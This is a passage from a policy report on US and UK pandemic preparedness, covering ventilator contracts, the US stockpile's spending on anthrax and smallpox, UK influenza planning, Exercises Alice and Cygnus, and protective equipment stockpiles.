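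The $504 million figure is weaker because it assumes that Philips would have sold 43,000 ventilators in a pandemic at a price agreed in 2014 for 10,000. The prices other customers paid for the EV300 in the same months are a better guide. A buyer in Florida bought 155 for $10,400 each. By that standard, the government overpaid by $4,600 per ventilator, or about $198 million on the full order. Some of that may have been a fair price for speed, since the Florida buyer did not ask Philips to multiply its output.

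On 31 August 2020, Philips announced that the health department was ending its contract early, after 12,300 deliveries. This reduces the overpayment to about $57 million by the Florida standard, before any cancellation fee. The department also cut short its contracts with Hamilton Medical and Vyaire. It said the stockpile was full, with nearly 120,000 ventilators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full*. The three cancellations removed about 70,000 ventilators from the original 198,000.

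Most of the cancelled ventilators were the more capable models. Branson and colleagues classed the EV300, all of Hamilton's models and one of Vyaire's two models as able to support the sickest COVID-19 patients. Ford and General Electric had delivered all 50,000 units of a much simpler ventilator, which the reviewers considered suitable for moving patients between wards or hospitals. Univision's *Government paid $336 million for ventilators unsuitable for Covid-19 intensive care units* (2020) reported that this model did not meet the health department's own minimum requirements. By the reviewers' figures, at most 53,000 of the roughly 130,000 ventilators that the government kept on order, about two fifths, were full-featured.

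HHS OIG audited the five largest contracts and found that ASPR had not always monitored the manufacturers' performance properly, so ASPR could not determine whether the spending had been reasonable. The purchase also made the maintenance problem much bigger. The stockpile had failed to keep 19,000 ventilators in service, and it now had six times as many, from many manufacturers whose parts are mostly not interchangeable.

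### Were ventilators the main constraint?

Forecasts in early 2020 put the US shortage at 45,000 to 160,000 ventilators, according to *A rapidly deployable individualized system for augmenting ventilator capacity*. Branson and colleagues note that the country did not run out in the first wave, although several cities came close to having to choose which patients would get one. In New York, where many hospitals were treating ten times their usual number of intensive care patients, a federal delivery of 2,500 ventilators covered the shortfall.

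The old stockpile worked much better for ventilators than for masks, despite the lapse in maintenance. One reason is that hospitals can reuse a ventilator and send it elsewhere when they no longer need it. The epidemic peaked at different times in different cities, and Seattle returned 400 ventilators while New York was struggling. The number of ventilators needed therefore depends on how many patients need one on the same day, which is far lower than the total over the whole pandemic. The 10,000 Philips ventilators would have increased the stockpile by half and let officials send machines out earlier. But the government had thousands of unused ventilators in mid-April, so the extra ones would probably not have saved many lives that spring.

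England had less spare capacity. Almost a third of its hospitals filled all their ventilator beds, including emergency ones, in the first wave, according to *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*.

Hospitals also began putting a smaller share of COVID-19 patients on ventilators. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, followed 8,516 COVID-19 patients in 88 American veterans' hospitals. The share put on a ventilator fell from 24.3% in March 2020 to 8.6% in August, and from 54% to 26% among intensive care patients. At the overall August rate, the same number of ventilators could serve nearly three times as many admissions. Patients were slightly less ill on arrival by then, which explains some of the fall, but doctors had also become more reluctant to use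 ventilators because so many ventilated patients died. Those deaths are not good evidence that ventilators did harm, since the sickest patients got them.

Ventilators are also hard to use well. The stockpile's main model, Vyaire's LTV 1200, came with a quick-start guide and a training video, but New York's doctors had no time for training and learned on the job. Its screen did not show the graphs they normally used to judge how a patient's lungs were responding. Some patients needed more pressure between breaths than the machine could supply.

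This experience counts against BARDA's original idea of a basic ventilator that almost anyone could run. ECRI, which evaluates medical equipment, concluded in 2023 that many models designed for stockpiling would be virtually useless in an emergency, according to TechNation. But better portable models seem to do well. *Association of ventilator type with hospital mortality in critically ill patients* compared advanced transport ventilators with standard intensive care machines in COVID-19 patients and found no higher death rate with the transport ventilators, although the study was too small to rule out a difference.

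Indirect evidence suggests that staffing was a more serious limit. Bravata and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age and severity of illness, intensive care patients were about twice as likely to die at a given time if their hospital was near its peak COVID-19 load than if it was at a quarter of the peak or less. Their data cannot separate the effects of a lack of nurses from those of a lack of beds or equipment. *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* found no general link between busy periods and worse outcomes in Austrian units, where rules set minimum staffing levels. The two studies cover different countries and different kinds of patients, so comparing them is risky, but their results are what one would expect if staffing matters a great deal.

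Branson and colleagues also considered an extreme second wave with 500,000 critically ill patients, and judged that the country would have far too little staff and space to treat them, however many ventilators it owned. They suggested that hospitals keep a few stockpile models for staff to practise on. ASPR has since worked with the American Association for Respiratory Care on 15 training videos, which are available to hospitals on its page *SNS Respiratory Support and Supplies*. The videos will help only if staff watch them before the next emergency, because in 2020 they had no time to do so once the patients arrived.

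## How the US stockpile came to be built around anthrax and smallpox

In the years before COVID-19, most of the stockpile's money went to drugs and vaccines for anthrax and smallpox, which officials feared an enemy might spread on purpose. Masks and ventilators were a small part of the purchases. Anthrax is a bacterial infection that people can get by breathing in spores, but they don't pass it on to each other. Smallpox is a viral disease that spreads from person to person. The last reported case was in 1977, so most people now have no immunity.

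### From threat to purchase

GAO's October 2022 audit describes how a countermeasure typically reaches the stockpile:

1. The Department of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents are a "material threat" to national security.
2. The health department estimates what each agent would do to public health. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), an interagency group founded in 2006, then recommends which products to hold and in what quantities. Its experts base the quantities on scenarios, for example by estimating how many people would need treatment.
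3. If no suitable product exists, BARDA pays a company to develop one. It can also buy the first batches before the FDA has approved the product, using a fund called Project BioShield.
4. Once the FDA has approved the product, the stockpile normally takes over the buying.
5. The stockpile stores the product and replaces it when it expires.

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 and gave it $5.6 billion for ten years. The money was meant to assure companies that the government would be a customer for products nobody else wanted. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* (2019) calls the project a "government-market guarantee" and counts 27 countermeasures bought through it.

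The process suited products that treat one known disease. Seven of PHEMCE's ten expert teams covered particular groups of threats, and the other three covered diagnostics, the needs of children and pregnant people, and the monitoring of products in use. No team specialised in protective equipment. Experts gave products credit for being useful against several threats, but this was only one of five criteria. The others were how critical the product was, how well it worked, how easily staff could use it, and how easy and cheap it was to maintain.

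### Why each new product squeezes the others

The stockpile eventually has to pay to store and replace what BARDA buys for it. Suppose BARDA buys $200 million of a new drug that lasts four years. After the handover, the stockpile has to spend about $50 million a year to keep the same amount in date, plus storage. If its budget is $600 million and a third goes on warehouses, staff and other running costs, it has $400 million for goods. Eight such drugs would use all of that, so to add a ninth, officials would have to let something else run down, such as masks.

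By February 2022 the stockpile held 20 products that BARDA had supported. The health department estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022, including $672 million to buy all the BARDA-supported products due to transfer to it and the rest to maintain its existing stock. Congress gave it $845 million. BARDA had already used $257 million of BioShield money to buy the stockpile eight products it could not afford.

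In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration asked for, but officials told GAO that the requests did not always reflect the full need. According to HHS OIG, while the CDC ran the stockpile, managers could not ask for more without taking money from other CDC programmes. BIO (2022), a biotechnology trade association, cited PHEMCE's estimate in urging Congress to give the stockpile about $1.66 billion for 2023, but Congress provided $965 million.

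Longer shelf lives make a stockpile cheaper to maintain. In 2009 the FDA extended the life of the main anthrax vaccine from three years to four, so a quarter fewer doses need replacing each year. The government paid the manufacturer, Emergent BioSolutions, $30 million under a clause in its contract, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Emergent to Receive $30 million From Contract To Supply Anthrax Vaccine BioThrax* (2009). For a stock of 14 million doses at about $21 each, the change would save roughly $25 million a year, which would cover the payment in a little over a year.

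### Where the money went

The health department committed about $4.8 billion to countermeasures from fiscal years 2015 to 2021, and nearly $3.5 billion of it was for anthrax and smallpox. These figures come from GAO's analysis of purchases of at least $1 million, which excluded COVID-19 relief funds. Kuiken and Gottron's report for Congress cites GAO for its statement that three-quarters of the money went to these two threats, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

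Some of this money could not have bought masks, but most of the rest also went to anthrax and smallpox. BioShield supplied $1.5 billion of the total, and officials can use it only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The stockpile's own appropriation, which could have bought masks, paid for $2.7 billion of countermeasures. Even if every BioShield dollar went to anthrax and smallpox, about $2 billion of the spending on those two threats must have come from that appropriation, or about three-quarters of what it spent on countermeasures.

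By contrast, the department spent about $33 million on ventilators from 2015 to 2019 and made no protective equipment purchase above $1 million. The mask-restocking programme described earlier would have cost $36 million a year, or about $250 million over seven years, which is 7% of the spending on anthrax and smallpox.

Even so, most products were still below PHEMCE's recommended quantities in July 2021. To stay within budget, the annual reviews had at times proposed holding less anthrax vaccine, and the 2015 review also proposed cutting anthrax antibiotics. Nobody had worked out the full cost of meeting every target, but one official told GAO it would take billions of dollars more a year.

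### An out-of-date threat list

The law required a review of the stockpile every year. In 2017, ASPR began reorganising PHEMCE, partly because of complaints that it made decisions too slowly. PHEMCE did not meet from 2018 to 2020, and nobody at ASPR was responsible for completing the reviews. The last review before COVID-19 described the stock as it was in March 2016, and PHEMCE's last strategy covered 2017 and 2018.

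The lapse in reviews probably had less effect than HHS OIG concluded. In its view, the stockpile could not identify what it needed without newer information, and therefore did not have enough when COVID-19 arrived. But the reviews guide purchases about three years ahead, so the missing 2017 review would have influenced spending for fiscal year 2020, which began only in October 2019. The next two reviews would have come too late. GAO also found that most of the recommended products and quantities were the same in 2015 and 2021. Officials kept them stable so that manufacturers could plan. If PHEMCE had kept meeting, it would probably have recommended much the same things.

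The strategy listed "emerging infectious diseases" as a high-priority threat, alongside anthrax, smallpox and pandemic influenza. But it did not mark emerging diseases or influenza as qualifying for special legal powers, including BioShield purchases. Planners also found it hard to decide what to buy for emerging diseases, because PHEMCE's method needed a scenario with a number of patients and a product to treat them, and they had neither for an unknown virus.

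The strategy's purchasing contracts covered anthrax, smallpox, influenza, chemical and radiological threats, and *Burkholderia*, a group of bacteria that includes the cause of glanders. They also covered field hospitals and general medical supplies. HHS OIG noted that the contracts did not specifically include protective equipment, although gloves were among the minor supplies.

ASPR has since fixed much of the process. GAO closed its recommendations after ASPR adopted new review procedures in June 2024 and began explaining the risks of shortages more clearly to Congress. ASPR's newer strategy calls for experts to update the scenarios for a quarter of the threats each year. A scenario could therefore be four years old before anyone revises it, about as old as the 2016 inventory was when COVID-19 appeared.

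### Why there were no testing supplies

Planners expected to recognise patients by their symptoms, so PHEMCE had no reason to set a quantity of tests to stockpile. Yet in 2009 Congress gave the stockpile emergency money for the H1N1 pandemic and required it to buy diagnostics, among other things. BARDA had also supported tests for Ebola and Zika, but some of these were for general commercial sale and the stockpile did not hold them.

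Nobody could have stored COVID-19 tests before the virus appeared, because a test kit has to detect a particular virus. But the stockpile could have held swabs, pipette tips and transport medium (the liquid that preserves a sample on its way to the laboratory), since all three are useful for many diseases.

During the pandemic, ASPR set a goal of holding a 90-day supply of 54 million swabs and 36 million each of transport medium and pipette tips. By October 2020 it had 18 million swabs and had met its goal for transport medium, but by March 2022 it had only about a million of each. It had no pipette tips on either date. A bigger reserve would have helped laboratories only after they had a working test.

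### The case for preparing for attacks

Supporters of the bioterrorism focus argue that the stockpile should cover the worst disasters, even rare ones. Smallpox released in an attack could spread through a population with almost no immunity, and by then it would be too late to start making vaccine. ASPR (2026) describes PHEMCE's mission as "being prepared for highly unlikely events". Robert Kadlec, who led ASPR when COVID-19 arrived, was especially worried that a foreign government would turn an existing virus into a weapon, according to Business Insider.

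Their argument about markets is stronger, because governments are almost the only customers for anthrax vaccine. VaxGen, a small company contracted to develop a new one, spent about $175 million of its own money before losing the contract. The Federation of American Scientists cited this kind of risk as the reason no large drug company had bid. If the government stops ordering a product like this, the only factory may close. PHEMCE's 2016 review named five products that the stockpile should buy to keep production going, and four were for anthrax and smallpox. GAO found that those four cost $1.7 billion from 2015 to 2021, more than a third of the countermeasure spending it examined.

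These purchases can also help in natural outbreaks. The stockpile supplied smallpox vaccine in 2022 to protect people against monkeypox, and some of its anthrax drugs also treat plague.

The last argument, that the stockpile deters attacks, is plausible for smallpox but only weakly supports the stockpile as a whole. An enemy has less to gain from releasing smallpox in a country that can vaccinate everyone, and Kuiken and Gottron report that the US has enough vaccine for a nationwide campaign. But an attacker could choose a disease that the stockpile doesn't cover, and attackers won't be much discouraged by supplies whose size is secret. *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2018) treats deterrence and preparedness as separate parts of biodefence, and a country can also deter attackers by being able to identify and punish them. Testing whether a stockpile has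 deterred anyone is also nearly impossible, since the absence of an attack has many possible explanations.

### The critics' case

Critics say that suppliers had too much influence over the stockpile. The New York Times' *How Emergent BioSolutions Put an ‘Extraordinary Burden’ on the U.S.’s Troubled Stockpile* (2021) contrasted the company's anthrax vaccine sales with the health workers who had to wear rubbish bags for protection. The reporters drew on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*, they found that the financial interests of a few biotechnology companies had largely driven the stockpile's budget decisions, and that Emergent's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the budget over a decade.

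The "nearly half" figure is credible. In 2011 Emergent won a five-year contract for 44.75 million doses of BioThrax, worth up to $1.25 billion (Powers, 2011, *Emergent BioSolutions Lands $1.25B BioThrax Contract*). The stockpile's regular appropriations for the next five fiscal years totaled $2.66 billion, so the contract equaled 47% of that if the government bought every dose. The price works out to about $28 a dose, up from $21 in a 2007 contract.

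Scientific American's *Anthrax vaccine* reports that Emergent spent more than $3.2 million on lobbying in 2011, the year of the big contract. CIDRAP's *Newspaper says lobbying helped sink anthrax vaccine* describes a 2007 newspaper report that Emergent's lobbying had helped end the contract of VaxGen, a potential competitor. The health department said it had cancelled the contract because VaxGen performed poorly. Emergent's spokeswoman said the lobbying had "ultimately served the national interest", because without it the government might have had no anthrax vaccine for civilians.

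She may have been right that the country needed a supplier. But a company with one main customer has an incentive to lobby whether or not its product is the best use of the money, so the lobbying is weak evidence about the vaccine's value. The lobbying does make it more important for independent experts to check the purchases, and PHEMCE was not meeting from 2018 to 2020.

Kadlec's decisions in that period drew particular criticism. According to The Week's *Trump official in charge of national stockpile bet big on smallpox*, which summarised a Washington Post investigation, he moved ASPR's focus away from natural outbreaks and left purchasing decisions to himself and a few advisers. His office agreed to buy up to $2.8 billion of smallpox vaccine from Emergent over ten years, at double the previous price per dose. Kadlec had once consulted for Emergent and had not disclosed this to the Senate.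 The office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), a Democratic critic, says he had received $360,000 for biodefence consulting.

These conflict-of-interest concerns are serious, but they can't explain why the stockpile originally concentrated on anthrax, because the $1.25 billion anthrax contract came six years before Kadlec took over ASPR.

Nabi (2026) argues in *Biodefense Blind Spot* that the government now has the opposite problem, because it confuses pandemics with bioweapons and its spending on pandemics crowds out defences against deliberate attacks. Natural viruses evolve in fairly predictable ways, but an attacker could use AI design tools to make a pathogen that evades existing vaccines, drugs and detection systems. Nabi would put more effort into checking orders for synthetic DNA, testing biological AI models before release, and tracing attacks to their source.

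This argument also counts against relying on old anthrax and smallpox products, since an engineered strain might resist them. Nabi's case against the pandemic stockpile is less convincing. Nabi describes its expansion, which cost almost $10 billion, as a reserve of broad-spectrum antivirals. But according to GAO, about $5.5 billion of the $6.1 billion in COVID-19 money for stockpiled supplies went to ventilators and protective equipment. A respirator filters airborne particles whether a virus is natural or engineered, so buying respirators should help against both kinds of threat.

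### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides partly disagree about probabilities. Suppose a respiratory pandemic comes once every 20 years, and an anthrax attack that calls for mass vaccination comes once every 100. The 2011 vaccine contract, at up to $250 million a year, cost about seven times as much as the mask-restocking programme would have. The vaccine would also be needed a fifth as often, so it would have to prevent about 35 times as much harm per event to be equally good value. That is possible if an attack on a large city would otherwise kill many thousands of people. These frequencies are only illustrative, and most of the intelligence that could improve them is secret.

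A better test would be how much protection the last few million doses add. Doctors can often cure anthrax with early treatment, and the stockpile already holds antibiotics. Health officials could model how many more people would survive an attack with the full vaccine stock than with antibiotics and half the vaccine. If the difference is small, they could have moved money to masks with little loss of protection against anthrax. The same test applies to smallpox vaccine once there is enough for everyone, though officials would also need to know the minimum orders needed to keep the factory open.

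The most useful evidence on the lobbying dispute would be a comparison of how much anthrax vaccine PHEMCE's experts recommended each year with how much the government bought. It would support the critics if the government bought far more than the experts recommended. If the government bought no more than that, it would suggest that the experts' own priorities and the cost of replacing old stock had left little for masks. The government has these figures, but GAO had to leave them out of its public report because the health department considers them sensitive.

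## The United Kingdom's plan for an influenza pandemic

From 2005 onwards, the British government's risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced, whereas the managers of the American stockpile did not put a natural pandemic first. The UK had a national strategy, a stockpile of protective equipment and a long record of exercises. In 2019 many people in the UK and abroad thought it was one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

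The fullest account of what went wrong comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which has legal powers to demand documents and evidence. Its chair, Hallett (2024), concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The phrase covers two mistakes, because planners chose the wrong virus and also left out most of the measures that might have slowed a virus down. The second mistake would have led to deaths even if the next pandemic had been influenza.

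### The 2011 strategy

The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a review of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it too. Its planning figures were severe: half the population would fall ill, up to 4% of those people would need hospital care, and 2.5% of them would die if no treatment worked. For the 2020 population, that gives:

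67 million × 50% × 2.5% = 837,500 deaths

The strategy aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks. That would mean 5,000 to 7,500 extra deaths a day at the peak.

British planners considered it almost certain that nobody could contain or wipe out a new virus, either where it first appeared or once it reached the UK. They thought local measures would do little to slow its spread across the country. They planned to reduce deaths with antiviral drugs at first, and with a vaccine once manufacturers had made one. The government would advise people to wash their hands and avoid close contact, and would encourage those who were well to carry on as normal. It would use legal restrictions only as a last resort. Most of the remaining work would be keeping hospitals running and dealing with the dead.

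Hallett praised parts of the strategy. It told ministers to weigh health against harm to society and the economy, and it called for plans that could adapt to many scenarios. But it gave ministers no set of measures to choose from and no way to judge which would be proportionate to a mild or a severe disease.

The strategy was also out of date. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant minor changes. When COVID-19 arrived, the UK's only national pandemic strategy was eight years old and took no account of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa or of MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), a deadly coronavirus disease first identified in 2012.

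### How one scenario came to stand for every pandemic

The government's risk assessments sorted possible emergencies into groups and described each group with one reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version that planners used to size their preparations. Infectious diseases in people had two. One was pandemic influenza and the other was an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new disease other than influenza. Hallett's report compares them:

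| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: people ill | New disease: deaths | New disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 assessment, the estimated death toll from influenza was about 4,000 times that from a new disease. COVID-19 has since killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the health department's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (DHSC, 2026), which replaced the 2011 strategy. That is a thousand times the estimate for a new disease and about a quarter of the estimate for influenza.

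The death figures in the two columns are not really comparable, because they rest on opposite assumptions about countermeasures. The influenza figure left out the effect of countermeasures, on the grounds that nobody could predict it. The 2019 figure for a new disease assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Neither scenario led planners to ask what they would need to trace and isolate people during a national epidemic.

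The low estimate of 200 deaths was based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003 but caused only one confirmed infection in the UK. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but said it could not estimate the impact. The health department still used SARS as its only model, and planners received the figure without the committee's uncertainty.

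Officials wrote no scenario for a coronavirus pandemic because they believed the influenza scenario already represented every pandemic. The 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded a risk as too unlikely only if it had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years, or roughly once in 100,000 years. Two new coronaviruses had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, so a coronavirus pandemic would easily have met that threshold.

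Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that the team lacked the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. That is a reasonable argument against developing many, but one extra scenario, for a SARS-like virus that spread as easily as influenza, would have exposed most of the gap in planning.

The assessments also gave false reassurance. From 2008 to 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for the plan and received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2014. Hallett was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. England had a specialist programme for dangerous infections that could trace contacts and isolate patients, but its four new treatment centres for airborne diseases had eight beds in total.

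### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

In 2016 the government rehearsed its response to both an influenza pandemic and a coronavirus outbreak. Exercise Alice, held in London in February, tested England's response to MERS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's use of quarantine against MERS the year before, and whether Britain could isolate people in hotels or should ask them to stay at home.

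Alice produced 12 actions, including developing a MERS test with a plan for laboratories to scale it up, writing a briefing on South Korea's outbreak, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. Nobody was given responsibility for any of them. The health department completed some in part, but never finished the South Korean briefing or the work on quarantine. By September 2016 it had put a study of quarantine in East Asia on hold because of the department's workload. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils that would have had to help, first heard of Alice in 2022.

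Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, more than 950 people from government departments, health services, local emergency partnerships and prisons responded to an imaginary influenza pandemic that infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The participants concluded that the UK's preparations were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, many about finding extra capacity in hospitals, care homes and mortuaries. One was that social care would need a great deal of support to take the patients hospitals planned to move there.

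The Cygnus scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so the players had no chance to stop the virus early. Alice had covered testing and isolation, but for only 50 cases. Hallett found that nobody at the health department or Public Health England, the agency responsible for infectious diseases, asked how Alice's measures could work in an outbreak as large as the one in Cygnus.

In February 2017, a ministerial committee agreed that officials should consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. It set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out this work, but the board's work plan left out all three points, and the committee never met again.

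Ministers discussed a voluntary lockdown three years before China imposed a compulsory one in 2020. George Osborne, who was chancellor until July 2016, told the Inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown was possible until China did it. This common excuse may still hold for a compulsory lockdown lasting months.

By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons was still incomplete. Officials had drafted an emergency bill and done some of the work on managing deaths, but had not finished the plans for extra capacity in health and social care. Several witnesses blamed the delays on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic planning. The readiness board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

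Yellowhammer caused delay, but the board had originally promised to finish all its work by early 2018, months before the no-deal work expanded. Hallett concluded that the board would have missed that deadline even without Yellowhammer. Yellowhammer also helped in some ways, because the government recruited about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could move to the pandemic response, and bought large numbers of gloves.

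### The protective equipment stockpile

The best count of the stockpile is in *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. The table gives the report's figures in millions of items. The last column shows the total in both stockpiles divided by the health department's April 2020 estimate of daily need.

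| Item | Target for influenza stockpile | In influenza stockpile, January 2020 | In EU exit stockpile, February 2020 | Daily need | Days' supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aprons | 160.6 | 104.6 | 2.6 | 16.5 | 7 |
| Gloves | 359.9 | 85.9 | 245.4 | 19.6 | 17 |
| Eye protection | 26.1 | 25.7 | under 0.1 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Gowns | 19.3 | 0 | under 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Face masks | 153.9 | 156.3 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 41 |
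| Respirators | 26.1 | 26.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 67 |

The days' supply is too generous, because the stock was for the whole UK and the estimate of need covered only England.

The influenza stockpile, including a few other products, held 401 million items against a target of 760 million. Gloves made up about three-quarters of the shortfall. Public Health England told the auditors that it had raised the glove target in 2019 and was planning to buy more. Without the gloves bought for a no-deal Brexit, the country would have had just over four days' supply.

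Meeting the targets would not have solved the problem. A full stock of aprons would have lasted about ten days at the rate they were used in April. Hallett (2026) explains in *Module 5 Report*, her later report on procurement, that the targets were too low because of the influenza scenario. The health department had sized the stockpile for one 15-week wave, for use only with hospital patients who had symptoms. The first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, and staff needed protection around far more patients because they could not tell which ones were infectious. The department had also expected care homes, family doctors and pharmacists to buy their own equipment, although adult social care employed about 1.5 million people, more than the National Health Service.

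Gowns were an exception because their target was high enough. The target of 19.3 million would have lasted about 48 days, but the stockpile held almost none. The government's advisers on respiratory viruses recommended adding gowns only in June 2019. The board overseeing the stockpile discussed the recommendation in October, and buying began in February 2020. By 21 April, central stores held 3% of one day's requirement. Purchases for the stockpile usually took about 12 months, so even gowns ordered as soon as they were recommended would have arrived in June 2020, after the worst of the first wave.

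Many of the respirators, which looked like the best-stocked item, were past their expiry dates. Wales had no in-date FFP3 respirators, the highest European grade, and Scotland had large amounts of several kinds of expired equipment. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had to get FFP3s from England, and those were due to expire by June. Hallett's procurement report also states that England had 3.8 million masks in January 2020, of which officials expected only 1.3 million, or 34%, to be in date and usable by April. The 34% can't be applied to the whole stock, because the auditors' figure was much larger, at 26.3 million respirators.

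Officials tested expired respirators and extended the shelf lives of those that passed. This was sensible, since the American tests described earlier found that most old respirators still filtered well. But the government left so much of the work until the emergency that it had little time to explain the new dates to health workers, who lost confidence in the equipment. Regular testing would have avoided the rush at little cost.

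Getting equipment out of storage was slow too. England kept its pandemic stock in a single warehouse in Merseyside. Emily Lawson, the health service official sent to investigate, called it "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to retrieve whole pallets and send them elsewhere to be divided into deliveries. Nobody had planned how to supply the tens of thousands of care homes and clinics that needed equipment.

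Like the American managers who left masks to the market, Public Health England relied on companies to refill its stockpile in a crisis, although it had contracts with them. Its buying company activated the contracts on 31 January 2020, but the suppliers could not deliver because most protective equipment came from China and countries around the world were trying to buy it at the same time. The buying company had no backup plan. Between February and July, the government spent £12.5 billion on protective equipment that would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices, according to the National Audit Office.

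Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's top civil servant, told the Inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out of equipment, though some places ran short. In surveys by unions and professional bodies that spring, at least 30% of participating doctors, nurses and care workers said they did not have enough. People with a complaint may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

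### Wrong virus or wrong response?

Matt Hancock, the health secretary from July 2018 to June 2021, told the Inquiry that the strategy rested on a "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He considered this a much bigger error than planning for influenza. Hancock had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited, since he had been in charge for 18 months before the pandemic and had not changed it. But he was probably right that the doctrine was the bigger error.

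If planners had prepared for a coronavirus but still believed they could not stop it, they might have bought gowns earlier and relied less on antiviral drugs, but they would still have had no mass testing, no large-scale contact tracing and no plan for quarantine. If they had instead kept influenza as the threat but planned to slow it down, they would have needed more laboratory capacity, a way to support people isolating at home, and rules for when to close schools or restrict travel. Nearly all of these measures would have been useful against COVID-19.

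Measures to slow the spread would have been useful against influenza too. Exercise Cygnus had already shown that the UK could not cope with the pandemic it was planning for. If these measures had prevented even a tenth of the 837,500 deaths in the planning figures, they would have saved about 84,000 people. They would also have given manufacturers more time to produce a vaccine.

The two errors are connected, though. Contact tracers can rarely keep up with influenza, so officials planning for it had some reason to think containment was hopeless. When the same government considered a SARS-like disease, it assumed that contact tracing would work.

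But contact tracing is only one way to reduce spread. Influenza almost disappeared from the UK in the winter of 2020–21, when COVID-19 restrictions kept people apart. This suggests that planners were too pessimistic about slowing an influenza pandemic. Britain still might not have been able to stop one, because fewer people would have any immunity to a pandemic strain, making it harder to control.

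Hallett distinguishes two aims that planners could have considered. Mitigation delays and flattens the peak, but a similar number of people eventually catch the disease. Suppression reduces infections so sharply that most people avoid the disease, at least for a while. The 2011 strategy described the effect of mitigation as uncertain and did not mention suppression.

Suppression can be extremely costly. The UK economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown, and some critics think governments should never impose one. But the potential cost is also a reason to plan. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Inquiry that officials had devised the lockdown "in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it or what it should achieve. People who think lockdown was a mistake have as much reason to want those questions settled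 in advance as people who think it came too late. Hallett argues that planners should have worked out the alternatives and the circumstances in which a lockdown might be necessary, not that they should have committed to one.

### Was the influenza plan adaptable?

Officials and scientists were right to put influenza first. Experts across the Western world had advised that it was the greatest pandemic threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. However, planners should also have prepared for a second pandemic scenario.

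Because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks, Hallett rejected some witnesses' description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The World Health Organization had listed both diseases as research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown pathogen that might cause the next pandemic.

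Officials also argued that much of an influenza plan would work for other diseases, or "ready for flu, ready for anything". The stockpile partly supports this argument, since its face masks met the influenza target and would have lasted about 41 days at the rate of use during COVID-19. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, said he "half" agreed with Hancock's criticism. He accepted that officials had not thought enough about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a practical plan for when everything else fails. This is a fair defence of what the strategy included, since any country might fail to contain a new virus.

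Hammond told the Inquiry that the system was supposed to identify useful capabilities and then adapt them quickly to whatever happened. But officials could adapt only capabilities that already existed, and Public Health England had never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. In pre-pandemic planning, a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous new disease meant a few hundred cases. One flexible preparation was a set of "hibernated" research projects, which scientists designed in advance so that the work could start as soon as a new disease appeared. The government committed about £3.8 million to them between 2009 and January 2020.

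Hallett treats the government's near-abandonment of the strategy in 2020 as evidence that the strategy was inflexible, but she also writes that it was never properly tested. These findings are hard to reconcile, because ministers may have dropped a plan that could have worked better with some changes. The lack of capacity to test people for the virus is better evidence against the strategy, because rewording it could not have supplied laboratories in March 2020. Wormald later told the Inquiry that his department had been "overreliant on plans, period" and now thought more about flexible capabilities.

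### What the government has changed

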